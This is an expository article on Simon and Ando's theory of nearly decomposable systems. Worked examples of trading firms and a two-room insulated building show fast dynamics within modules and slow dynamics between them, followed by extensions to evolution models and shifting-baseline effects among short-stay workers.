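# Fast dynamics within modules and slow dynamics between them in nearly decomposable systems

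## What a nearly decomposable system is

A nearly decomposable system is one whose parts fall into groups, called modules, with strong interactions inside each module and weak, but not zero, interactions between modules. In a large company, for example, people usually deal with others in their own department far more than with people in other departments, but the departments still interact. Such systems tend to change at two speeds. Each module quickly settles into its own internal balance, while the balance between modules shifts much more slowly. The economist Herbert Simon and his student Albert Ando worked out the mathematics in 1961, and ecologists, computer scientists and neuroscientists have since used it.

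Economists rarely study a whole economy at once. Someone who studies the market for wheat treats wages and the price of steel as fixed, although wheat has some small effect on both. Economists call this partial equilibrium analysis, and strictly speaking it is valid only if the ignored links are zero, which they almost never are. Simon and Ando (1961) sought to justify the practice in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. Earlier work had dealt with systems that split into wholly independent subsystems. Simon and Ando showed that a system with weak links between its subsystems behaves like a combination of two simpler systems. One is a set of independent subsystems, which accounts for the short run. The other has a single variable for each subsystem and accounts for the long run.

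Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, brought the argument to political scientists. Their examples include the economist who studies a single country while paying only secondary attention to the rest of the world, and the division of social science into disciplines, each of which takes as given what the neighbouring ones study. They warned that if the things a researcher holds fixed in fact respond to the system under study, the results may have little bearing on any real problem. The effects of a weak link also accumulate, so a leak of one percent a month that is negligible at first becomes substantial over ten years.

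### The state and the matrix

Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, illustrate the theory with three small countries whose companies trade heavily at home and a little across the borders. The simpler example below uses invented numbers and only two countries, with firms 1 and 2 in the first and firms 3 and 4 in the second.

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. Here it is the cash that each of the four firms holds, written $x(t)$ for month $t$. Suppose that every month each firm keeps 69% of its cash, pays 30% to the other firm in its own country and pays 1% to one firm abroad. Firm 1 trades with firm 3, and firm 2 with firm 4. These shares fit into a square table, a matrix, with a row and a column for each firm:

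$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}0.69&0.30&0.01&0\\0.30&0.69&0&0.01\\0.01&0&0.69&0.30\\0&0.01&0.30&0.69\end{pmatrix}
$$

Each row shows how to calculate one firm's cash next month. In the first row, firm 1's cash next month is 69% of its own cash now, plus 30% of firm 2's and 1% of firm 3's. Calculating all four rows gives next month's state, written $x(t+1)=A\,x(t)$.

The large numbers sit in two square blocks along the diagonal, one block for each country. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, write a matrix of this sort as a sum, $A=A^*+\epsilon C$. In the example the sum is

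$$
A=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0.30&0&0\\0.30&0.70&0&0\\0&0&0.70&0.30\\0&0&0.30&0.70\end{pmatrix}}_{A^*}+\;0.01\,\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&1\\1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{C}
$$

The matrix $A^*$ describes the same economy with the border closed. It has blocks on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A system with such a matrix is decomposable, which here means that it consists of two separate systems that can be studied independently. The matrix $C$ shows who trades with whom across the border, and its entries of −1 account for the money that firms send abroad and no longer keep. The small number $\epsilon$, here 0.01, is the coupling strength, an upper bound on the strength of the links between modules. The system is decomposable when $\epsilon$ is zero and nearly decomposable when $\epsilon$ is small but above zero.

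Now let every firm keep 40% of its cash and pay 20% to each of the other three:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0.40&0.20&0.20&0.20\\0.20&0.40&0.20&0.20\\0.20&0.20&0.40&0.20\\0.20&0.20&0.20&0.40\end{pmatrix}
$$

This system is densely coupled. No grouping of the firms puts the large numbers inside blocks and the small ones outside, so the border between the countries no longer matches any division in the flow of money. Dense coupling also appears in research models. Shpak and colleagues looked for near decomposability in models of evolving populations, with groups of similar genotypes as the modules. They found it over a fairly wide range of cases when mutation is rare, but it seemed hard to get under recombination, where offspring mix the genes of two parents.

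### How weak is weak

No single value of $\epsilon$ separates nearly decomposable systems from the rest. Fisher and Ando explain that what counts as "sufficiently weak" depends on how much error is acceptable. A closer approximation requires weaker links between modules, but for any nonzero error tolerance, some link strength above zero is weak enough. Meyer and Wessell divide the sum of the entries outside the blocks by the sum of all entries. This ratio is 0.01 for the trading economy above and 0.40 for the densely coupled one. They also set no cut-off, and use the ratio to compare systems.

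Near decomposability depends on how strong the links between modules are relative to the links inside them. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, express the condition in terms of time, requiring that whatever is in a module take longer to escape from it than the slowest module in the system takes to settle. One slow module can therefore blur the separation between fast and slow dynamics for the whole system. If firms 3 and 4 paid each other only 1% a month, their country would take about as long to reach its own balance as the two countries take to even out between themselves, and a border flow of 1% would no longer be weak. This makes near decomposability hard to confirm in practice, because inspecting one module alone is not enough.

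The choice of $\epsilon$ also determines what counts as a module. Simon (1962) gives an example from chemistry in *The Architecture of Complexity*. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while the hydrogen bonds between molecules have energies of about 10. The modules are molecules if the threshold is just below the strength of a covalent bond, and clusters of molecules if it is below the strength of a hydrogen bond.

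### Modes and relaxation times

The modes of the matrix determine the two speeds. A mode is a pattern of deviations across the whole system that keeps its shape as it shrinks or grows at a single rate. Most states change shape from month to month.

Suppose that firms 1 and 2 each hold 20 more than the average of all four firms, and firms 3 and 4 each hold 20 less. By the first row of the matrix, firm 1's deviation from the average next month is 69% of 20, plus 30% of 20, minus 1% of 20, or 19.6. The same calculation gives 19.6 for firm 2 and −19.6 for the other two. Every deviation shrinks to 98% of its previous size, so the pattern stays the same, and 0.98 is the mode's eigenvalue. After $t$ months, each deviation is $0.98^t$ times its original size.

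The relaxation time of a mode is the time its deviation takes to fall to $1/e$, or about 37%, of its starting size. For an eigenvalue $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the relaxation time is $-1/\ln\lambda$. The four-firm economy has four modes, whose patterns are the same for all three matrices.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue, border closed | Eigenvalue, 1% across the border | Relaxation time, 1% across the border | Eigenvalue, densely coupled |
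|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms equal | 1 | 1 | never decays | 1 |
| Firms 1 and 2 above average, 3 and 4 below | 1 | 0.98 | about 50 months | 0.20 |
| Firms 1 and 3 above, 2 and 4 below | 0.40 | 0.40 | about 1 month | 0.20 |
| Firms 1 and 4 above, 2 and 3 below | 0.40 | 0.38 | about 1 month | 0.20 |

The last two patterns are inequalities within the countries. They are fast modes, and opening the border hardly affects them. The second pattern, the inequality between the countries, is a slow mode. It lasts forever if the border is closed, but a flow of one percent across the border is enough to remove it over some years. In the densely coupled economy, every inequality decays at the same rate and disappears in less than a month, so none of them is a slow mode.

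This holds more generally. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, shows that when a quantity such as money or probability moves around without being lost, a nearly decomposable matrix has one eigenvalue close to 1 for each module, and the remaining eigenvalues stay clear of 1. The eigenvalues close to 1 carry the slow changes. (Courtois writes "nearly completely decomposable", because in that stricter vocabulary a merely decomposable system may still have links that run one way.)

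### Simon's two propositions

In 1962 Simon summed up the theory, without equations, in two propositions. The short-run behavior of each module is almost independent of that of the others. In the long run, each module depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

Any state is a sum of modes, so we can easily trace the four firms from any starting state and see what an economist would get wrong by ignoring the border.

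| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| After 5 months | 58.5 | 57.7 | 22.1 | 21.7 |
| After 5 months, ignoring the border | 60.4 | 59.6 | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| After 100 months | 42.7 | 42.7 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| After 100 months, ignoring the border | 60.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At five months the closed-border forecast is off by about 2 for each firm, but it correctly predicts the main change, which is that firms 1 and 2 have evened out with each other, and so have firms 3 and 4. This illustrates the first proposition. At a hundred months the same forecast is off by 17 and also gets the main change wrong.

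The second proposition is about how to repair the forecast, and the repair is cheap. Replace each country's two firms with one number, their total cash. Next month the first country has 99% of its own total plus 1% of the other's. Starting from totals of 120 and 40, this two-number model gives 85.3 and 74.7 after a hundred months, which matches the full calculation. A number that stands for a whole module in this way is an aggregate variable. It works because a module that has settled keeps its internal proportions, so that, as Fisher and Ando note, one index can stand for all the variables in it. (In the example the totals are exact even before the firms settle, because every firm sends the same share abroad. Real systems are less tidy, and there the aggregate is an approximation that becomes good once the fast modes have died away.)

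The proof is for linear systems, where doubling a cause doubles its effect. The simplest case, which Simon also used, is heat leaking between the rooms of an insulated building. In 1962 Fisher and Ando reported an extension to one important class of nonlinear systems. The theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply to a program with folders or an organisation with departments. It has to be checked that the links between the parts are weak and that the system responds in roughly the way the proof requires.

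Simon thought that the check would often succeed. Very few possible matrices are nearly decomposable, but he held that such systems are common in nature and society, and pointed to molecules, industries and formal organisations. He admitted that there was a selection effect, since people might find complex systems without this structure too hard to understand and so seldom use them as examples. In Simon's main example, most industries deal heavily with only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so the theory has to treat it separately. Many other systems that look modular also have a part with strong links to nearly all the rest.

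### Short stays and slow changes

Simon also suggested that people near the bottom of an organisation probably attend to the fast changes inside one module, while those near the top attend to the slow changes between modules. He based this on the general belief that executives higher up plan further ahead.

A clerk who joins firm 1 for a month and is responsible only for its books is a short-horizon worker, meaning a person or AI system that works on one bounded piece for a short time and is judged on that piece alone. During that month, the gap between firms 1 and 2 shrinks by more than half, which the clerk will almost certainly notice. The gap between the countries shrinks by 2%, which the clerk could mistake for noise. This second change is an example of drift, a slow change in an aggregate variable that is small within any one worker's stay. Fifty clerks in a row could each do a month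 of faultless work while most of the gap between the countries disappeared.

One remedy is a persistent agent, a single one that stays with the project throughout, remembers it and acts for its long-run outcome. Another is a persistent record that outlasts every worker, such as a log, a test suite or a design document. For example, a ledger of the two countries' totals for every past month would let a clerk see the drift at a glance on the first day.

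People who run long software projects with AI systems now face a practical choice between one persistent agent that keeps track of slow changes and a succession of short-horizon workers who rely on a record. This is partly because some safety researchers would rather not build AI that pursues goals over years. The theorem doesn't settle whether short-horizon workers with the right record can carry a long project. It guarantees that a few aggregate numbers are enough to follow the slow part of a nearly decomposable system, but somebody still has to pick the right numbers, notice when they change and have the authority to act.

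## An insulated building and the theorem behind it

Simon illustrated the theorem with a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones. If the temperatures start out very uneven, then after several hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though there may still be large differences between rooms. After several days those differences have almost disappeared too.

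Simon described the building with a matrix that has one number for each pair of cubicles, the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. The number is zero for two cubicles that share no wall, small for two on either side of a room wall, and large for two with only a partition between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, as they did for the firms in the two trading countries.

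### Two rooms with two cubicles each

Two rooms are enough to see how this works. Cubicles 1 and 2 are in the first room, and 3 and 4 in the second. The numbers are again invented. Each hour a cubicle's temperature moves towards that of the other cubicle in its room by 0.3 of the difference between them, and towards that of each cubicle next door by 0.0025 of the difference. For cubicle 1 this gives

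$$
x_1(t+1)=x_1+0.3\,(x_2-x_1)+0.0025\,(x_3-x_1)+0.0025\,(x_4-x_1)
$$

where the temperatures on the right are those at hour $t$. Collecting the terms in $x_1$ leaves it with a weight of 0.695. The other cubicles work the same way, so the matrix is

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}0.695&0.3&0.0025&0.0025\\0.3&0.695&0.0025&0.0025\\0.0025&0.0025&0.695&0.3\\0.0025&0.0025&0.3&0.695\end{pmatrix}
$$

and the coupling strength $\epsilon$ is 0.0025.

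The building is so symmetrical that its modes are easy to guess, and one line of arithmetic is enough to check each guess.

- All four cubicles one degree above some reference temperature: next hour each is at $0.695+0.3+0.0025+0.0025=1$ degree above it. The eigenvalue is 1, and the pattern never decays.
- The first room one degree above the average of the building, the second one degree below: $0.695+0.3-0.0025-0.0025=0.99$.
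- Cubicle 1 one degree above the average, cubicle 2 one degree below, and the second room at the average: $0.695-0.3=0.395$. The second room stays put, because what it gains from one neighbour it loses to the other.
- The same pattern in the second room: 0.395 again.

The relaxation time of the difference between the rooms is $-1/\ln 0.99$, or about 100 hours. For the differences inside the rooms it is $-1/\ln 0.395$, or about 1 hour.

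Let the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 12 and 10 degrees. The average of the building is 18. The first room averages 25 and the second 11, which is 7 degrees either side of 18. Inside the first room the cubicles are 5 degrees either side of their average, and inside the second, 1 degree. Each of these pieces belongs to one mode and shrinks at that mode's rate, so the temperatures at any later hour are

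$$
\begin{aligned}
x_1(t)&=18+7\,(0.99)^t+5\,(0.395)^t\\
x_2(t)&=18+7\,(0.99)^t-5\,(0.395)^t\\
x_3(t)&=18-7\,(0.99)^t+(0.395)^t\\
x_4(t)&=18-7\,(0.99)^t-(0.395)^t
\end{aligned}
$$

| Hour | Cubicle 1 | Cubicle 2 | Cubicle 3 | Cubicle 4 | Difference inside room 1 | Gap between room averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 13.9 |
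| 5 | 24.7 | 24.6 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 0.1 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

After five hours the ten-degree difference inside the first room has fallen to a tenth of a degree, while the gap between the rooms has barely changed. That gap takes about a hundred hours to fall to 5.1 degrees.

### Four phases

The building passes through four phases: short-run dynamics, short-run equilibrium, long-run dynamics and long-run equilibrium. The boundaries between them depend on how much error is tolerable. If the tolerance is 10%, the short-run dynamics last until the differences inside the rooms have fallen to 10% of their starting size. The short-run equilibrium then lasts until the gap between the rooms has shrunk by 10%, and the long-run dynamics last until only 10% of the gap is left.

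| Phase | Hours | What changes | Can one treat each room as if it were alone? | Is one thermometer per room enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-run dynamics | 0 to 2.5 | Each room evens out | Yes | No |
| Short-run equilibrium | 2.5 to 10.5 | Very little | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run dynamics | 10.5 to 229 | The rooms even out with each other | No | Yes |
| Long-run equilibrium | After 229 | Almost nothing | No | Yes, and one for the whole building would do |

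The last two columns follow Shpak and colleagues' distinction between splitting a system up and summarising it. At first, one can split the building into rooms but cannot yet summarise each room with a single temperature. Later, one can summarise each room this way but can no longer split the building into rooms. One can do both only during the short-run equilibrium.

"Equilibrium" is a slightly misleading name for the second phase, because heat crosses the wall between the rooms from the start. The flow is fastest at first, when the temperature gap between the rooms is widest. The gap shrinks by 0.14 degrees in the first hour and by only about 0.05 in the hundredth. For the first few hours this slow change is too small to matter beside the fast one, and for a few more hours it is too small to matter at all.

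Meyer and Wessell use the middle phases, which they call short-term stabilization and middle-run evolution, to find groups in data. Simon and Ando knew the modules and wanted to know how the system changes over time, but Meyer and Wessell start without knowing the groups. They run a similar process on the data and stop it partway to see which numbers have become nearly equal. In the same way, someone who had lost the building's floor plan could work it out from the thermometers at hour five, when two show about 24.7 degrees and two about 11.3.

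In a building with more levels of division, temperatures would even out at more speeds. If the rooms were grouped into wings with thicker walls between them, temperatures would even out more slowly between wings than between rooms. Simon described a long chain of this kind in physics, where the vibrations of molecules have lower frequencies than those of the electrons around a nucleus, which in turn have lower frequencies than processes inside the nucleus. He also noted that the thermodynamics of irreversible processes, such as the flow of heat along a metal bar, assumes equilibrium at the microscopic scale and disequilibrium at the large scale, as in the third phase of the building.

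### The two theorems

Simon and Ando proved that any linear system with weak enough links between its modules goes through these phases. The building illustrates their two theorems, but stating them requires one more piece of notation.

To get the temperatures at hour $t$, one multiplies the starting temperatures by the matrix $t$ times over, that is, by $A^t$. This power splits into one term for each eigenvalue:

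$$
A^t=Z_a+0.99^t\,Z_b+0.395^t\,Z_c
$$

$$
Z_a=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad
Z_b=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad
Z_c=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Multiplying a state by one of the $Z$ matrices gives the part of that state that belongs to the corresponding modes. For the starting temperatures, $Z_a$ gives 18 degrees everywhere, $Z_b$ gives 7, 7, −7 and −7, and $Z_c$ gives 5, −5, 1 and −1. (Here $Z_c$ covers both fast modes, since they have the same eigenvalue. In general each mode has a $Z$ of its own.)

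The first theorem compares the system with its decomposable version $A^*$, in which the walls between modules are perfect. In the form that Shpak and colleagues give, it reads: for any tolerance $\xi>0$, however small, there is a coupling strength $\epsilon_\xi$ such that whenever $\epsilon<\epsilon_\xi$,

$$
\left|Z_{kl}-Z^*_{kl}\right|<\xi
$$

for every entry $k,l$ of every fast mode's $Z$. In words, weak links between the modules hardly alter the fast modes.

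The second theorem is about time. For any set of tolerances, it guarantees that if $\epsilon$ is small enough there are four times $T_0<T_1<T_2<T_3$, with these properties for every part of every module:

- after $T_0$, the module's own fast modes are negligible beside its settled level;
- from $T_0$ to $T_1$, everything that has come in from other modules is negligible;
- after $T_2$, all the fast modes together are negligible beside the slow ones;
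- after $T_3$, everything is negligible beside the single mode with the largest eigenvalue.

For the building, at a tolerance of 10%, $T_0$ is 2.5 hours, $T_1$ is 10.5 hours and $T_3$ is 229 hours. $T_2$ can follow $T_1$ directly because the fast modes have decayed well before then.

### The spectral argument

The proof is called spectral because it works with the eigenvalues, which mathematicians call the spectrum of a matrix. It starts from the closed building. With perfect walls each cubicle keeps 0.7 of its own temperature and takes 0.3 of the other's. The eigenvalues are then 1 and 0.4 for each room, and

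$$
(A^*)^t=Z_a+Z_b+0.4^t\,Z_c
$$

Small changes to a matrix make small changes to its eigenvalues. Opening the wall slightly changes the eigenvalues from 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4 to 1, 0.99, 0.395 and 0.395. In the closed building, the slow and fast eigenvalues are 0.6 apart. If the shifts are much smaller than this gap, each fast mode of the open building has an obvious counterpart in the closed one.

**The fast modes keep their patterns too.** This is the first theorem, and it holds exactly in the symmetrical building because the same $Z_c$ appears in both formulas. The theorem leaves out the slow modes because they have no particular patterns in the closed building, where the two rooms never interact and any pair of room temperatures lasts forever. Once the wall leaks, the slow modes have two distinct patterns, one with both rooms equal and one with one room warmer than the other. Each pattern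 involves both rooms equally, so neither corresponds to anything that happens inside one closed room. Only their sum does, since $Z_a+Z_b$ replaces each cubicle's temperature with the average of its own room.

**For a while, the open building therefore behaves like the closed one.** Subtracting one formula from the other gives the whole error of treating the wall as perfect:

$$
(A^*)^t-A^t=(1-0.99^t)\,Z_b+(0.4^t-0.395^t)\,Z_c
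$$

The factor in front of $Z_c$ is never above 0.005. The factor in front of $Z_b$ starts at zero and grows by about 0.01 an hour, so it stays small for many relaxation times of the fast modes. This is Simon's proposition that, in the short run, each module behaves almost independently of the others. But the error eventually becomes large, because $1-0.99^t$ keeps rising towards 1.

**By then the fast modes are gone, and the slow modes are nearly flat inside each room.** Every part of a mode shrinks at the same rate, which for a slow mode is 1% an hour. A temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room would shrink by about 60% an hour on its own. It can therefore persist in a slow mode only if heat leaking through the wall keeps re-creating it, and a weak leak can sustain only a small difference.

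**One number per room is then enough.** If both cubicles in a room have the same temperature, it no longer matters which of them the heat comes from. Adding up the links gives a smaller matrix for the two room averages:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0.995&0.005\\0.005&0.995\end{pmatrix}
$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.99, the two slow eigenvalues of the full building. When a module's parts settle at different levels, one weights the links between modules by the proportions in which each module settles when it is closed off. This calculation requires only the closed modules and the weak links between them, not the fast modes of the whole system. This is Simon's second proposition, that modules affect one another only through their aggregates.

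The argument can also be followed by looking at the powers of the matrix directly, as Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes them. For the building,

$$
A^5\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.493&0.483&0.012&0.012\\0.483&0.493&0.012&0.012\\0.012&0.012&0.493&0.483\\0.012&0.012&0.483&0.493\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
A^{500}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.252&0.252&0.248&0.248\\0.252&0.252&0.248&0.248\\0.248&0.248&0.252&0.252\\0.248&0.248&0.252&0.252\end{pmatrix}
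$$

Each row shows how much each of the four starting temperatures contributes to one cubicle's present temperature. After five hours, cubicle 1's temperature depends almost equally on its own starting temperature and cubicle 2's, and hardly at all on those in the room next door. The two rows for each room are nearly identical, so almost no trace remains of which cubicle in that room began warmer. After five hundred hours, all four rows are nearly identical, and almost no trace remains of which room began warmer either.

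### What the averages leave out

The example fits the theory better than most real systems would. Every cubicle has the same links to the room next door, so a room loses heat at a rate that depends only on its average temperature. Suppose instead that the four cubicles stand in a row and only cubicles 2 and 3 touch the wall between the rooms, with a link of 0.01. The total leak is unchanged, but all of it now passes through two cubicles.

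In this lopsided building, the slow mode varies slightly within a room. The cubicle by the wall stays about 3% closer to the building's average temperature than the cubicle at the far end, for as long as the rooms differ in temperature. The two-number model gives a slow relaxation time of 99.5 hours, and the true figure is 101.2. With a link one-tenth as strong, the 3% falls to about 0.3%. Weakening the links therefore makes the approximation more accurate and makes it last longer. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the accuracy depends on the coupling and on the internal structure of the modules.

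The small error bears on Simon's argument with the physicist W. M. Elsasser. Elsasser held that the effects of a living cell's microscopic structure can't simply average out, because over a long enough time the details of its protein molecules will influence the cell at every level. Simon replied that near decomposability makes it possible to separate the details that control slow development from those that control fast metabolism.

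In the lopsided building, Elsasser is right in principle. If cubicle 1 starts ten degrees warmer than cubicle 2, slightly less heat leaks out in the first hours than if the two start equal, so the room's later average is higher, but only by about 0.04 degrees. Simon's reply is convincing for any system whose links are this weak, but it doesn't show that the links in a cell are this weak.

### How good the wall must be

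Whether a short-run equilibrium exists depends on the tolerance. The building has one that lasts eight hours at a 10% tolerance, but none at 1%. The differences inside the rooms take 5 hours to fall to 1% of their starting size, but the gap between the rooms has already shrunk by 1% after the first hour, so the leak is no longer negligible by the time the rooms settle.

A better wall barely changes how fast the rooms settle, but it delays the time at which the leak begins to matter, roughly in proportion. A large enough improvement therefore creates a phase in which the rooms have settled and the leak does not yet matter. With links one-fifth as strong, or 0.0005, both times are about 5 hours and the phase is just about to appear. With links one-tenth as strong, it lasts from hour 5 to hour 10.

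Tightening the tolerance tenfold therefore requires a much smaller $\epsilon$. Under the theorem, some $\epsilon$ is small enough for any chosen tolerance, but in an actual building the walls fix $\epsilon$, and the tolerance they allow may be looser than we would like.

Even at 1%, one thermometer per room is enough from about hour 5 onwards, whether or not the temperatures ever held steady. Following only the slow change requires each room to settle much faster than the temperature difference between the rooms shrinks.

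### One-way links and nonlinear systems

Heat flows both ways through a wall. Many other links run mainly one way, and they can be strong. Fisher and Ando discuss several arms races at once, in which the countries in each race respond mostly to their rivals' weapons. Suppose that at least one country in race B also responds strongly to the weapons in race A, while nobody in race A pays much attention to race B. The matrix then has the form

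$$
\begin{pmatrix}A_1&\epsilon E\\B&A_2\end{pmatrix}
$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ describe the two races, $B$ holds the strong one-way links, and $\epsilon E$ holds the weak links in the other direction. The original theorem doesn't cover this, because $B$ isn't small.

Ando and Fisher proved a second theorem that allows strong links in one direction, with substantially the same results. This can work because when $\epsilon$ is zero, one corner of the matrix contains only zeros, and the eigenvalues of the whole matrix are those of $A_1$ and $A_2$, whatever $B$ contains. Strong links from the first race to the second can change how far the second moves, but they can't create new speeds, because the second race doesn't affect the first.

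The comparison has to change, however, because in the short run we can ignore only the weak links. We have to work out race A first and then race B, with race A's weapons as an input, so race B is no longer independent in the ordinary sense.

In another of Fisher and Ando's examples, voters move between political parties from one election to the next, and people who don't vote count as a party of their own. Even if a group of minor parties loses many voters to the major ones, one can work out the minor parties' strengths relative to each other by looking at the group in isolation. This holds even when one minor party loses more voters to the major parties than another does, because, Fisher and Ando explain, the calculation includes those losses indirectly. Every voter ends up somewhere, so a party that loses more of its voters to the major parties retains fewer, other things being equal.

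Both theorems apply to linear systems. The building would be nonlinear if a door between the two rooms opened whenever their temperatures differed by more than ten degrees. The link between the rooms would be weak when the door was closed and strong when it was open, so no single $\epsilon$ would describe it.

*Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) extended the results to one kind of nonlinear system, which describes prices in an economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all the inputs to production doubles the output. Similar results hold for the asymptotic behavior of these prices, the pattern they approach over time. Constant returns preserve much of the simplicity of linear systems, because scaling everything up by the same factor changes nothing essential. The swinging door lacks this property, so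 the extension does not apply to it.

### A hallway that touches every room

Household consumption is the sector with strong links to most of the others, so Simon modified the notion of decomposability "slightly" to accommodate it.

Suppose the building also has a hallway the size of one cubicle, which exchanges 0.1 of the temperature difference with each of the four cubicles every hour. These links are only a third as strong as the links within a room, and the wall between the rooms insulates as well as before.

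One strongly connected part, the hallway, has removed most of the separation between fast and slow dynamics. The eigenvalue of the difference between the rooms falls from 0.99 to 0.89, and its relaxation time falls from about 100 hours to under 9. After five hours, the gap between the room averages is 7.8 degrees instead of 13.3. Heat now flows from the warm room to the hallway and from there to the cold room, so it no longer matters much how well the wall between the rooms insulates.

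Simon's remedy still works for some purposes. Given a record of the hallway's temperature, one can calculate each room's temperature history almost independently of the other's, because the direct link between them is still weak. An economist can likewise study an industry by taking consumer demand as given. But the remedy preserves only the division into modules. The slow change still takes nine hours instead of the expected hundred, so anyone who considers only the walls between neighbouring rooms will badly overestimate how long temperature differences last.

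### Populations that mutate and recombine

Shpak and colleagues tested the condition outside textbook examples, on models of evolution. In these models some genotypes have high fitness, meaning they leave many offspring, and genotypes a few mutations away leave fewer. Biologists picture this as a landscape of peaks and valleys. There was good reason to expect two speeds, with a population spreading quickly around the nearest peak and crossing the valleys only rarely.

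The state of the system is the number of individuals with each genotype, and a module is a peak and the genotypes within a few mutations of it. The matrix combines the fitness of each genotype with its chance of mutating into another. Shpak and colleagues require the weakest flow within any module to be much greater than the strongest flow out of any module. For organisms with a single copy of each gene, the equations are linear when they count individuals instead of percentages, so the theorem applies.

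For a genotype with $n$ gene positions, mutation is rare enough to meet the condition if its chance at each position is well below $1/n$. Most models of sequence evolution set that chance at around $1/n$, so the approximation is unlikely to be close for them.

The landscape mattered less than expected. Even a flat one, with no peaks or valleys, meets the condition in a rather trivial way when mutation is rare, because nearly all offspring are copies of their parents and so stay in the same module. Rare mutation also slows the fast dynamics within modules, since populations spread within a module by mutation too. The peaks can't differ too much in fitness. If one is far higher, the population around it takes over the whole landscape before the population around the lower peak has settled.

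They then computed examples with five gene positions, giving 32 genotypes. With two equally high peaks and a mutation rate of 0.01 per position, the aggregate model predicted the final distribution with a mean-square error of around 0.01. At a rate of 0.001, the error was around 0.00001.

A harder case had a sharp peak with unfit neighbours and a slightly lower peak with fit ones. When mutation is frequent, the population ends up around the lower peak, because mutants there do better. At a mutation rate of 0.1 the aggregate model predicted this, but with an error of nearly 0.2. At 0.001 the population ended up on the higher peak and the model was accurate again.

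Recombination fits the theorem's conditions much less well. Suppose that modules are groups of genotypes that match at certain positions, and that each offspring takes each gene from either parent with equal probability. If two parents differ at $d$ of those positions, their offspring falls in the first parent's module with probability $(1/2)^d$, which is 1/2 at $d=1$ and 1/8 at $d=3$. The flow out of a module is about as large as the flow within it, so the links between modules are too strong for the theorem to apply.

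The equations are also nonlinear here, because the result of a mating depends on both parents. Shpak and colleagues therefore tested a linear approximation around a supposed short-run equilibrium. Failing this test is good evidence that a system doesn't have the four phases, but passing it would show only that the first phases are possible, because the approximation may not hold once the population has moved far from that equilibrium.

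They could restore the condition by making recombination rare, so that most individuals copy themselves, but this would satisfy it only trivially, as before. They left open a more interesting possibility, that individuals choose mates similar to themselves. Most matings would then take place within a module, and the links between modules might be weak even though every individual recombines.

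## How shift workers miss slow change between rooms

Suppose caretakers look after the hypothetical two-room building in five-hour shifts. Each one reads the first room's average temperature on arriving and on leaving, and reports any change of more than half a degree. The rooms start at 25 and 11 degrees, as before, and we assume for now that the thermometer is perfectly accurate.

The first room's average at hour $t$ is still $18+7\,(0.99)^t$. The first caretaker sees it fall by 0.34 degrees, and each later caretaker sees a smaller drop.

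| Shift | Hours | Fall during the shift | Fall since hour 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 5 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 45 to 50 | 0.22 | 2.76 |
| 20 | 95 to 100 | 0.13 | 4.44 |

Nobody reports anything in a hundred hours, although the room has cooled by 4.4 degrees, almost nine times the reporting threshold. All twenty caretakers followed the rule correctly, but it told them to measure change from the start of their own shift, so the baseline fell with the temperature.

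If the first caretaker writes "25.0" on the wall and the others compare their readings with that number, the second caretaker raises the alarm at hour 8, when the fall passes half a degree. This caretaker stays no longer than before and cares no more about the building's future, so the difference is due only to the written number.

### Baselines that move

Ecologists call the caretakers' mistake shifting baseline syndrome, a term from fisheries science. People treat the state of nature they have known as normal, so a long decline can look small to each generation. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared the perceptions of older and younger people, or of more and less experienced ones. Of the 64 measures with a clear direction, 55 showed that older people had the higher baseline, meaning they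 remembered a richer environment or perceived more change. For depleted natural resources, mostly fish, 22 of 23 measures showed this.

The evidence is weaker than those counts make it look. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result whether or not it was statistically significant, and fisheries researchers who found no effect may not have published. All the studies surveyed people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people over time. Some older people may remember a decline that never happened, though most studies came from places where the environment was getting worse.

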